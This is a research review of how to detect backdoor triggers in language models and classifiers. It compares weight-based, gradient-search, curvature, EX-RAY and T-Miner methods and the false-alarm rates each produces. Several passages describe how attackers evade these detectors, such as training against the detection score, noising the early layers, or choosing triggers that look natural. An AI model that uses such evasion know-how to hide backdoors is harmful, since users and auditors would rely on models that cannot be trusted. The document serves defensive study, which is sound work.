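A change in the training recipe alone can mislead a detector that relies on clean controls. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) compares a suspect model's weights with those of several clean fine-tunes of the same base model. For each token, the method measures how strongly fine-tuning changed the early layers' response, then how many standard deviations that change is from the clean average. The method recovers nothing without the clean models, because even two unrelated clean fine-tunes rank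 the tokens similarly, with a correlation of 0.78.

With matched clean controls, the top-ranked token was part of the planted trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models. But when the training recipes differed, the method flagged two of six clean models. Rescaling the weight changes to a common size removed both false positives. In a more extreme case, Lelle found that a threshold set on add-ons of one size flagged every clean add-on of twice that size.

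### Gradient searches return jailbreaks

Hughes and colleagues also tried GCG, the gradient search that entrants used in the 2023 contest, and a modified version that suppresses the model's internal signal for refusing. Neither ever recovered a planted trigger. Both found jailbreaks, strings that make a model comply with requests it would normally refuse. The modified version found stronger jailbreaks but came no closer to the trigger.

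The 2023 contest had the same outcome, with nearly perfect success rates and recall no better than chance. In *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026), the search returned mostly garbled strings unrelated to the planted triggers. Yet on 712 harmful questions, their average success rate was less than 5% below that of the planted triggers, and in several models it was higher. The paper presents this as validation of its detection method. But Meade and colleagues found such strings in models that nobody had poisoned, so a high success rate does not by itself validate a detector.

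The abstract of *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, a workshop version of the ToxScreen research, says that searching for backdoors in poisoned models is "likely to surface jailbreaks instead".

### Curvature as a filter

A planted trigger and a jailbreak can produce the same harmful answer. Hughes and colleagues suspected that they do so in different ways: a jailbreak weakens the model's refusal signal, while a trigger disconnects the signal from the weights that normally produce it. To test this, they first measured the signal:

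$$B(\theta, x) = \langle h(\theta, x), \hat{d} \rangle$$

Here *h* is the model's internal activity on input *x*, and *θ* is the weights of its last few layers. *d̂* is the direction in which *h* differs between requests the model refuses and requests it answers. For the backdoors that change the tone, *d̂* is the corresponding direction for sentiment.

They then measured how closely the input and the weights work together in producing the signal:

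$$M = \frac{\partial^2 B}{\partial \theta \, \partial x}, \qquad \sigma_1 = \sigma_{\max}(M)$$

The gradient of *B* with respect to the weights indicates how much each weight matters to the signal. *M* describes how these gradients change when the input changes slightly, and *σ*<sub>1</sub> is the size of the largest such effect. Because *M* contains second derivatives, Hughes and colleagues call this a curvature analysis. For each candidate *c*, they divide the value with the candidate by the value without it:

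$$\rho(c) = \frac{\sigma_1(x_c)}{\sigma_1(x_\varnothing)}$$

In a toy model with one weight *w* and one input number *x*, *B* = *wx*(1 − *s*), where *s* is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 otherwise. The second derivative with respect to *w* and *x* is then 1 − *s*. Here *w* is 2 and *x* is normally 3.

| Input | Refusal signal *B* | *σ*<sub>1</sub> | *ρ* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 6 | 1 | – |
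| With a jailbreak that lowers *x* to 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| With the planted trigger | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The refusal signal collapses in both cases, but only the trigger lowers *ρ*. Real models are much messier, and experiments are needed to tell whether they behave this way.

Hughes and colleagues plotted each candidate's ratio against its success rate in the look-up. They report that keeping only candidates with a success rate of at least 30% and a ratio of at most 0.80 removes most of the false triggers and retains nearly all the planted ones. The names "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama" had ratios between 0.14 and 0.22, which suggests that the filter detects use of the backdoor, even by a string that nobody planted. In the companion post, combining curvature with the refusal signal recovered the planted trigger 42% of the time, compared with 0% for both gradient searches.

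The results are promising, but they don't establish how well the filter works. Hughes and colleagues claim low false-trigger rates but give no figure beyond "most". Their description of the method sets the limit at 0.70, while the results use 0.80. If they loosened it after seeing the data, the filter will probably do worse on new models. The plot also averages the planted triggers over the attack objectives, which leaves one point per model size and could hide individual failures.

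The choice of candidates is another weakness. The list consisted of harmless controls, single tokens, common words and phrases from the same categories as the semantic triggers. It apparently did not include the strings GCG found, so the filter has not been tested on the optimised jailbreaks it would most need to reject. The comparison with the gradient searches is also uneven, because those searches had to construct a string, while the curvature scan only had to choose one from a list.

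The published results do not cover clean models either. A natural trigger might also disconnect the refusal signal, and running the scan on the controls would show how often this happens. An attacker who knew about the filter could also train against it. When Khilar added the weight-based detection score to a model's training objective as a penalty, the method no longer recovered the trigger in either of two models, and the backdoor still worked every time. Hughes and colleagues did not try this with curvature.

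### Is an easily jailbroken model suspicious?

Hughes and colleagues found that their backdoored models were significantly more vulnerable to ordinary jailbreaks. They suggest that an auditor can learn something even without finding the trigger, because a broadly jailbreakable model is itself anomalous. Some of Lelle's results also support this idea. Lelle measured the average success rate over a set of random opening phrases and how far the best phrase stood out. Together, these measures detected 83% to 87% of the poisoned add-ons without a false alarm, even when none of the phrases resembled the trigger.

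However, all of Lelle's clean add-ons were competently trained for the same task. A clean model with poor safety training would look quite different, because it would already comply with many harmful requests and a large share of random tokens would appear to succeed in a look-up. Its refusal signal would be weak even without an added string, so *σ*<sub>1</sub> might be small and the auditor would learn little from the ratio *ρ*. Such a model would look much like ToxScreen's most jailbreakable models, except that it would have no outlier, and in some of those models the planted trigger was not an outlier either.

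Such clean models are not rare. Meade and colleagues, for example, found that a group of models fine-tuned only on good answers was easy to attack. Backdoored models are presumably much rarer in public circulation, so an auditor who flagged every easily jailbroken model would mostly flag clean ones.

The sign also misses many backdoors. OLMo 3 complied with 1% of harmful requests without the trigger and 64% with it, and the 70-billion-parameter Llama went from 0% to 40%. Neither model's compliance rate without the trigger looks suspicious, though that rate isn't the same as openness to jailbreaks.

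By the standard in the companion post, a backdoor matters only if the model passes a regular audit, since otherwise nobody would deploy it. A model that anyone can jailbreak should fail such an audit whether or not someone poisoned it. Attackers can also try to hide the side effects. Hughes and colleagues trained some backdoored models to match the original model's behaviour on clean inputs. This mostly prevented the refusal backdoors from taking hold, but in the models that survived the training, backdoors for a negative tone still produced that tone about 68% of the time with the trigger and only 3% of the time without it.

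Hughes and colleagues also propose using truthfulness tests to help detect backdoors. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions, the backdoored models' accuracy differed from the clean controls' by up to 10 points, while other abilities changed little. Refusal backdoors lowered accuracy, and sentiment backdoors raised it. An auditor without a matched control can't see this difference, because a score a few points high or low looks normal on its own.

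The public base model is a more realistic comparison when the supplier names it. If the base model resists ordinary jailbreaks and the fine-tuned version doesn't, the fine-tuning weakened it, through either poisoning or carelessness. That would justify examining the supplier's training data more closely, but not accusing the supplier of poisoning it.

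## What natural and planted triggers share, and what separates them

ToxScreen's matched controls show which effects come from the poison, but someone who downloads a model has no such control. If they find a working trigger, its behaviour is the main evidence of its origin. The table compares the natural triggers from the earlier sections with planted ones. Specificity is the degree to which the effect depends on one exact string and produces one particular output.

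| Case | Origin | How found | Strength | Specificity | Transfer to other models | Did it make a detector flag a clean model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal adversarial triggers | Spurious features in SNLI, unknown for GPT-2 | Gradient search | Up to 99% of inputs | One output, often one exact wording | Good for SNLI words, patchy for chat models | Not tested |
| Under-trained tokens | Tokenizer and model trained on different text | Embeddings and repetition tests | Model often can't repeat the token | Many different outputs | Some fail in several models with the same vocabulary | Not tested |
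| "Tibet" in DeepSeek-R1 | Unknown, perhaps alignment training | Guessing | 4 to 8 points more flawed code | Related subjects have similar effects | Also in a model trained on R1's answers | Not tested |
| Empty answers to graders | Unknown, but unintended | A failed training run | Up to 95% accepted | Similar phrases also work | Graders from four developers | Not tested |
| Separators in prompts | Unknown | Trying 30 characters | "?" halves GPT-4o's accuracy | No particular wrong answer | Worst character varies | Not tested |
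| Triggers in downloaded text classifiers | Probably the training data | Trigger inversion | Over 80% of texts | One label | Tested only for images | No verdicts reported |
| Triggers in code models | Partly word–label correlations | Trigger inversion | Mostly under 10% | One output | Partial | No verdicts reported |
| Unplanted strings in contest models | Natural, or a side effect of poisoning | Mostly gradient search | Nearly 100% in 2023 | One output | Not tested | No clean models |
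| Planted triggers | Poisoned data or altered weights | Several methods | Usually over 90%, sometimes very weak | Often spreads to similar strings | To models built on the poisoned one, at least for images | – |

No column separates the planted triggers from all the others. The last column is almost empty because researchers did not flag a clean model and trace the false alarm to the trigger in any of these cases. The most direct evidence comes from two scanning methods from 2021, both of which include a filter for natural triggers.

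### A vulnerability, whoever caused it

Tao and colleagues treat natural triggers as security flaws. So do Chen and colleagues, who compare them to ordinary software bugs, which nobody intends but attackers can still exploit. They describe how a natural trigger can do harm when an attacker finds it by searching the model or a substitute trained on its answers, or when a user types it by accident. Such accidents are plausible in code, where the triggers are names of variables and functions.

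In one respect, natural triggers are more dangerous than planted ones. Planting a trigger requires access to the training data or the weights, whereas anyone who has the finished model can search it for natural triggers. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) makes a similar point, noting that its cryptographic backdoors work only for people who know a secret key, while anyone can potentially exploit a naturally occurring adversarial example. Some natural triggers also work on several models, so an attacker may be able to use one widely.

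Ignoring triggers that have an innocent explanation would also help attackers, who could choose triggers that look accidental, such as another empty phrase that a grader accepts.

Nearly every model might fail a scan for triggers, as all 14 of Tao and colleagues' text classifiers would have, so a flag would not help a buyer choose between models. A score for how easily an attacker can manipulate each model would be more useful.

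### Noise to filter out before accusing anyone

*EX-RAY* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) argues that backdoor scanners need a low rate of false warnings, as virus scanners do. The paper says that a model's creators "should not be blamed" for natural backdoors, because these are inevitable when classes resemble one another. In a clean image model the researchers downloaded, a 25-by-25-pixel patch made the model classify 78% of hummingbird pictures as a junco, another small bird. The patch looks like a junco's eye and beak, and a model has to respond to such features to tell the two birds apart.

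Liu and colleagues think users should respond differently to planted and natural triggers. In their view, a model with a planted backdoor is malicious and nobody should use it, but a model with natural triggers is usable with some care. They also found planted backdoors easier to remove than natural triggers, which may reflect a real similarity between classes that retraining cannot change. They suggest that publishers release a measure of how similar a model's classes are, so that users know what to expect.

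In Liu and colleagues' tests on models from TrojAI's second round, ABS, a scanner based on trigger inversion, caught 254 of 276 models with polygon triggers but also flagged 218 of 552 clean models, a false alarm rate of 39%. They had deliberately let ABS search for fairly large triggers, which raised the rate.

In the same round, only two of the 72 clean test models were flagged by at least half of the teams. The two results are compatible, because ABS with the new filter topped that round's leaderboard when Liu and colleagues wrote. APL counted each team's best submission, so its candidates were probably the false alarms that remained after teams filtered out most natural triggers.

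### Symmetric feature differencing

The filter in *EX-RAY* tests whether a trigger, such as a patch ABS might find that makes a model classify hummingbirds as juncos, consists of the features that normally distinguish the two classes.

1. Take clean pictures of both birds and record the model's internal features at a late layer.
2. Find the smallest set of features that, when swapped between the two groups, makes the model classify hummingbirds as juncos and juncos as hummingbirds.
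3. Do the same for hummingbird pictures with and without the patch.
4. Compare the two sets. If they overlap heavily, call the patch natural.

Each set is a list of numbers between 0 and 1, one per feature, which indicate how much of the feature to swap. If *M*<sub>1</sub> is the list from step 2 and *M*<sub>2</sub> the list from step 3, the patch is natural if

$$\sum_i \min(M_1[i], M_2[i]) > \beta \cdot \min\left(\sum_i M_1[i], \sum_i M_2[i]\right)$$

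where *β* is a threshold between 0 and 1. In an invented example with five features, *M*<sub>1</sub> is (0, 1, 0.5, 0, 1). A patch with the list (0, 1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.8) has an overlap of 2.0, which is 83% of the smaller total, 2.4. A patch with the list (1, 0, 0.2, 0.8, 0) has an overlap of 0.2, or 10% of the smaller total. The first patch looks natural and the second looks planted. The model passes if all the triggers that ABS found are natural.

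Swapping in both directions matters because a trigger can also work by suppressing the features of the original class. In round 2, a version that swapped in only one direction raised the same 19 false alarms as the complete method but caught 157 backdoored models instead of 198.

The filter reduced false alarms from 218 to 19 but also removed 56 correct detections. Across all the datasets, it removed 78% to 100% of false alarms and up to 30% of correct detections. The published version, *Complex Backdoor Detection by Symmetric Feature Differencing* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2022), presents the same idea as a way to find large planted triggers. Scanners that look only for small triggers miss these.

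The test assumes that an attacker will use features unrelated to the difference between the classes. A planted trigger that resembled a junco's beak could pass as natural. The method also needs clean examples of two classes, so it doesn't transfer easily to a model that writes text.

### T-Miner's outlier test

*T-Miner* (Azizi, Tahmid and colleagues, 2021) scans text classifiers for triggers without using real text. It trains a second model to rewrite strings of random words so that the classifier changes its answer, and penalises that model for adding different words each time. The added words are candidate triggers, and T-Miner keeps those that flip the classifier's answer on at least 60% of 200 nonsense texts.

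Clean models also have phrases this strong, so T-Miner applies a second test. It compares the classifier's internal representation of each candidate with those of random phrases that already receive the target label. If a candidate's representation is an outlier, T-Miner flags the model. Azizi and colleagues expected planted triggers to be outliers, unlike universal adversarial triggers.

In the main test, T-Miner flagged all 240 backdoored models and three of the 240 clean ones. All three were among the 40 clean classifiers for Yelp restaurant reviews. Phrases such as "delicious wonderful perfect" caused these false alarms, and "delicious" appeared in 20% of the positive training reviews. The classifiers had learned a strong correlation that any reader would recognise, so these phrases are borderline natural triggers, like "compelling refreshing refreshing".

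Attackers could weaken T-Miner, a backdoor detector, by using very common words as triggers. It then missed 25 of 150 backdoored models. In 63 of the 125 it caught, it recovered no word of the planted trigger and flagged the model because of another phrase, which acted as a trigger though nobody had planted it. The poisoning may have made these phrases stand out, since T-Miner rarely flagged clean models, but an auditor who reported one as the attacker's trigger would still have been wrong.

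### No general line without assumptions

Both filters assume that planted triggers look different from natural ones inside the model. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue that every defence must make an assumption of this kind, because planted patterns can be indistinguishable from features already in the data. They studied how to find poisoned examples in a training set of images, but their argument also matters for trained models.

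In one experiment, researchers pasted generated images of hats onto pictures of cats in ImageNet, a large image dataset, without changing the labels. Classifiers trained on this data tended to label test pictures containing a hat as cats. The poisoned pictures look plausible, and the dataset could have been the same without an attacker if someone had collected cat pictures from a website for owners who dress up their pets. A detector with access only to the data or the model would have to produce the same result in both cases.

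An attacker may not need to plant a trigger. Adding a tennis ball to a picture can make an ordinary ImageNet classifier answer "tennis ball". Khaddaj and colleagues also cite an earlier finding that adding antlers to pictures makes CIFAR-10 models more likely to answer "deer".

They identify four kinds of assumption in existing defences and explain how each can fail:

- **Poisoned examples look different inside the model.** An attacker who knows this can train the difference away.
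- **The trigger has a certain form, such as a small size.** A hat breaks this assumption.
- **Poisoned examples don't help the model on clean inputs.** An attacker can use correctly labelled examples, which may help.
- **Clean data has enough strong, common features for a good model.** Many useful features are rare, so a defence that ignores rare features loses accuracy.

Khaddaj and colleagues propose a different assumption, that the planted trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. They define strength by how much one more training example with the feature changes the model:

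$$s_\phi(k) = g_\phi(k+1) - g_\phi(k)$$

Here *φ* is a feature, such as a red square in the corner, and *g<sub>φ</sub>*(*k*) is the average output on examples with the feature when the training data contains exactly *k* other examples with it. The output measures how strongly the model favours the example's label. If the average is 1.0 with 20 other red-square pictures and 1.3 with 21, the feature's strength at 20 is 0.3. A common feature such as grass would have a strength near zero, because one more picture of grass hardly changes the output.

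The argument for assuming that the planted feature is the strongest is that a stronger natural feature would make a better trigger, so a defence would have no reason to single out the planted one. This is a good answer for someone who wants a safe model, but it does not help someone who wants to know whether there was an attack.

The method identified poisoned pictures well in seven of eight CIFAR-10 settings. In the eighth, where 5% of the pictures carried the trigger, half the dataset already contained so many that one more made no difference. Training on 30% of the data instead of 50% solved this. But Khaddaj and colleagues trained 100,000 models for each setting, and all eight datasets were poisoned. A clean dataset also has a strongest feature, so the method would presumably flag harmless examples in it.

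### "Respond Spanish:" and ordinary instructions

Hughes, Xing and colleagues make a related argument about language models. Their example is the phrase "Respond Spanish:", which they say "sort of is" a backdoor, mechanistically, and they say a model contains a nearly infinite number of such things. Following instructions, after all, means changing behaviour when certain words appear. They conclude that a defender has to know the attacker's aim.

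Their second reason is that a well-made backdoor leaves no trace until the trigger appears, so a defender who doesn't know what to look for can't find it. This goes too far, because BAIT and Microsoft's scanner both used traces of memorised training data to find planted backdoors without knowing the particular trigger or target. Khilar also found triggers in the weights without knowing the aim. But these methods needed other assumptions, such as heavy memorisation or access to clean models, so they do not refute the broader claim that some assumption is necessary.

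People can often tell an instruction from a planted trigger because an instruction's words explain its effect. "Respond Spanish:" explains why the model answers in Spanish, whereas "CalatheaOrnata" has nothing to do with help for bank robbers. This test doesn't separate planted triggers from optimised strings. Akar's German suffix, for example, has an effect that its words don't explain, even though nobody planted it.

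A malicious trainer might also plant a backdoor that nobody can detect. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* describes models that look exactly like honestly trained ones but let the trainer change any answer with a small, secret alteration to the input. For an input of *d* numbers, the alteration is about *d<sup>ε</sup>* in size for some small *ε*, compared with about √*d* for naturally occurring adversarial examples. With *d* = 10,000 and *ε* = 0.1, that is about 2.5 instead of 100.

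Khilar points out that the cryptographic proofs assume an attacker who constructs the weights directly. Another theoretical result suggests that if an attacker can install a backdoor by poisoning data, a defender with the weights can in principle reconstruct it. Poisoned models may therefore be easier to detect than the proofs imply, though some in Khilar's experiments escaped detection.

### Tests for a suspicious trigger

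An auditor can test a working trigger in several ways, and most scanners test its strength. Strength is a good measure of how dangerous a trigger is, but it doesn't reliably show whether someone planted it, because poisoning doesn't always have a stronger effect than ordinary training. It did for the small patches in TrojAI's round 11. But "tomatoes", a natural trigger, flipped 90% of reviews, and many of the planted triggers in the 2023 contest were weaker than other strings nearby. An attacker can also make a planted trigger look weak to a scanner, as Yan and colleagues showed with lightly trained backdoors.

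Specificity may not reliably separate planted triggers from natural ones. Hughes and colleagues count a backdoor as stealthy partly if the behaviour appears only with the intended trigger. If attackers achieved this, an auditor should suspect a string whose close variants have no effect. But the effect of a planted trigger often spreads to other strings, as it did from "Joe Biden" to "Donald Trump". Khilar suggests that fine-tuning on one trigger plausibly makes close variants work too, so looking for the exact string may be the wrong goal. Some natural triggers are also very specific, such as the suffixes for Jev, which lost nearly all their effect when Liu, Wang and Xiao deleted or reordered words.

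How much the outputs vary is more informative. A string that produces the same strange sentence after every question is hard to explain as an accident, since an under-trained token usually produces varied outputs. Microsoft's similarity test uses this difference, but it will miss planted behaviours that vary with the question, such as TrojAI's invented advertisements.

Testing whether a trigger survives rephrasing assumes that planted triggers are more robust than natural ones. Peraton's test on the SaTML strings suggests that a trigger that does not survive is probably an optimised string, but one that does could be planted or natural.

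A reference model helps more, as long as it is clean and was trained in a similar way to the suspect model. Khilar's method needs the base model and about five clean fine-tunes of it. For the planted trigger "Quartz ledger:", it ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens without running the suspect model. An attacker who left the early layers out of training and filled them with random noise escaped detection in all eight models tested, and the backdoor still worked every time.

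An auditor without such models can try the string on models from other developers. If it works there too, it is probably natural, as with the empty answers to graders, unless all the developers trained on the same poisoned web text. If it doesn't work, the auditor learns little, because many natural triggers don't transfer either.

To tell planted triggers from natural ones, Hughes and colleagues favour checking whether the effect matches a harmful aim. This rules out "Respond Spanish:" and most other harmless instructions, but not jailbreaks, which also work on clean models. Knowing the aim also did not lead them to the trigger. They measured the size of the internal signal for refusal, and in four of six models it was almost identical in the backdoored and clean versions. The test excludes very little in classifiers, where an attacker might want any of the wrong labels.

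### How many flags would be right

As the earlier example with a 5% false alarm rate showed, most flags are wrong if backdoors are rare. In general, if *π* is the share of models that are backdoored, and a detector catches 90% of them and flags 10% of clean ones, the share of its flags that are right is

$$\frac{0.9\pi}{0.9\pi + 0.1(1-\pi)}$$

Suppose a detector flags 90% of backdoored models and 10% of clean ones. If half of 1,000 models are backdoored, 90% of its flags are correct. If only ten are backdoored, 9 of its 108 flags are correct, or about 8%.

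The same calculation for the two 2021 methods gives the following shares of correct flags. The ABS figures come from the polygon triggers in round 2.

| Detector | Backdoored models caught | Clean models flagged | Flags right if half are backdoored | Flags right if 1% are backdoored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example above | 90% | 10% | 90% | 8% |
| ABS alone | 92% | 39% | 70% | 2% |
| ABS with symmetric feature differencing | 72% | 3% | 95% | 17% |
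| T-Miner | 100% | 1.25% | 99% | 45% |

If 1% of models are backdoored, the example detector would need a false alarm rate of about 0.1% for 90% of the models it flags to be backdoored. Evaluators would have to scan about 3,000 clean models without a single false alarm to show with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than this. None of the detector tests in the earlier sections used more than a few hundred clean models.

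Scanning flagged models a second time would help if the second scanner's mistakes were independent of the first's. In the example with ten backdoored models, a second scanner with the same rates would leave about eight correct flags and ten false ones, so 45% would be right. But two scanners that invert triggers are likely to find the same natural trigger, so the second check should use a different kind of evidence, such as a reference model.

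### Where false alarms come from

Natural triggers are only one cause of false alarms. The table lists the causes that the studies support or suggest.

| Cause | Supporting case | Quality of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Words that legitimately favour a label | T-Miner flagged three clean Yelp classifiers | Direct, and the researchers checked the phrases |
| Classes that look alike | ABS flagged a clean TrojAI model with two nearly identical signs | Direct, with a worked example |
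| A search that allows large triggers | ABS flagged over 400 of 552 clean models at a limit of 3,200 pixels | Direct, since the researchers varied the limit |
| Too few clean examples | ABS flagged 355 of 504 clean models in round 4 | Plausible, but the rounds also differed in other ways |
| Inaccurate models | TrojAI's teams had to filter out misclassification errors | Reported without figures |
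| Memorised text | A harmless sequence raised one clean model's score in Peraton's test | Direct, but only one model |
| Failed searches with lenient scoring | GCG flagged 24 of 55 clean models in the BAIT study | Direct, but specific to that adaptation |
| Differences in training recipe | Khilar's method flagged two of six clean models | Direct, since rescaling removed the false alarms |
| Strong adversarial training | TrojAI's candidates often had the highest levels | A correlation in some rounds |
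| Luck among many candidates | ToxScreen's look-up tried about 24,000 tokens | A calculation, with no recorded false alarm |
| Under-trained tokens | Some turned up in searches on Llama 2 | A suspicion, with no detector test |

The first two rows of the table are the clearest evidence that triggers in clean models cause false alarms. In both cases, the trigger at least partly reflects something the model should have learned. No study in the table traced a false alarm to a spurious feature like "nobody" in SNLI.

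Triggers are harder to classify when they are large or when few sample pictures are available. With only a few pictures, ABS can find a pattern that fools the model on those pictures but on few others, which makes it too unreliable to count as a natural trigger. Testing the pattern on new pictures would reveal this, but TrojAI gave teams only two to five clean pictures in round 4, compared with 10 to 20 in earlier rounds.

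Adversarial training may also prevent false alarms. TrojAI introduced it in round 3 to suppress natural triggers, and Liu and colleagues found that ABS then flagged fewer clean models at the same trigger size. Adversarial training may therefore remove natural triggers from most models while making a few look unusual in other ways.
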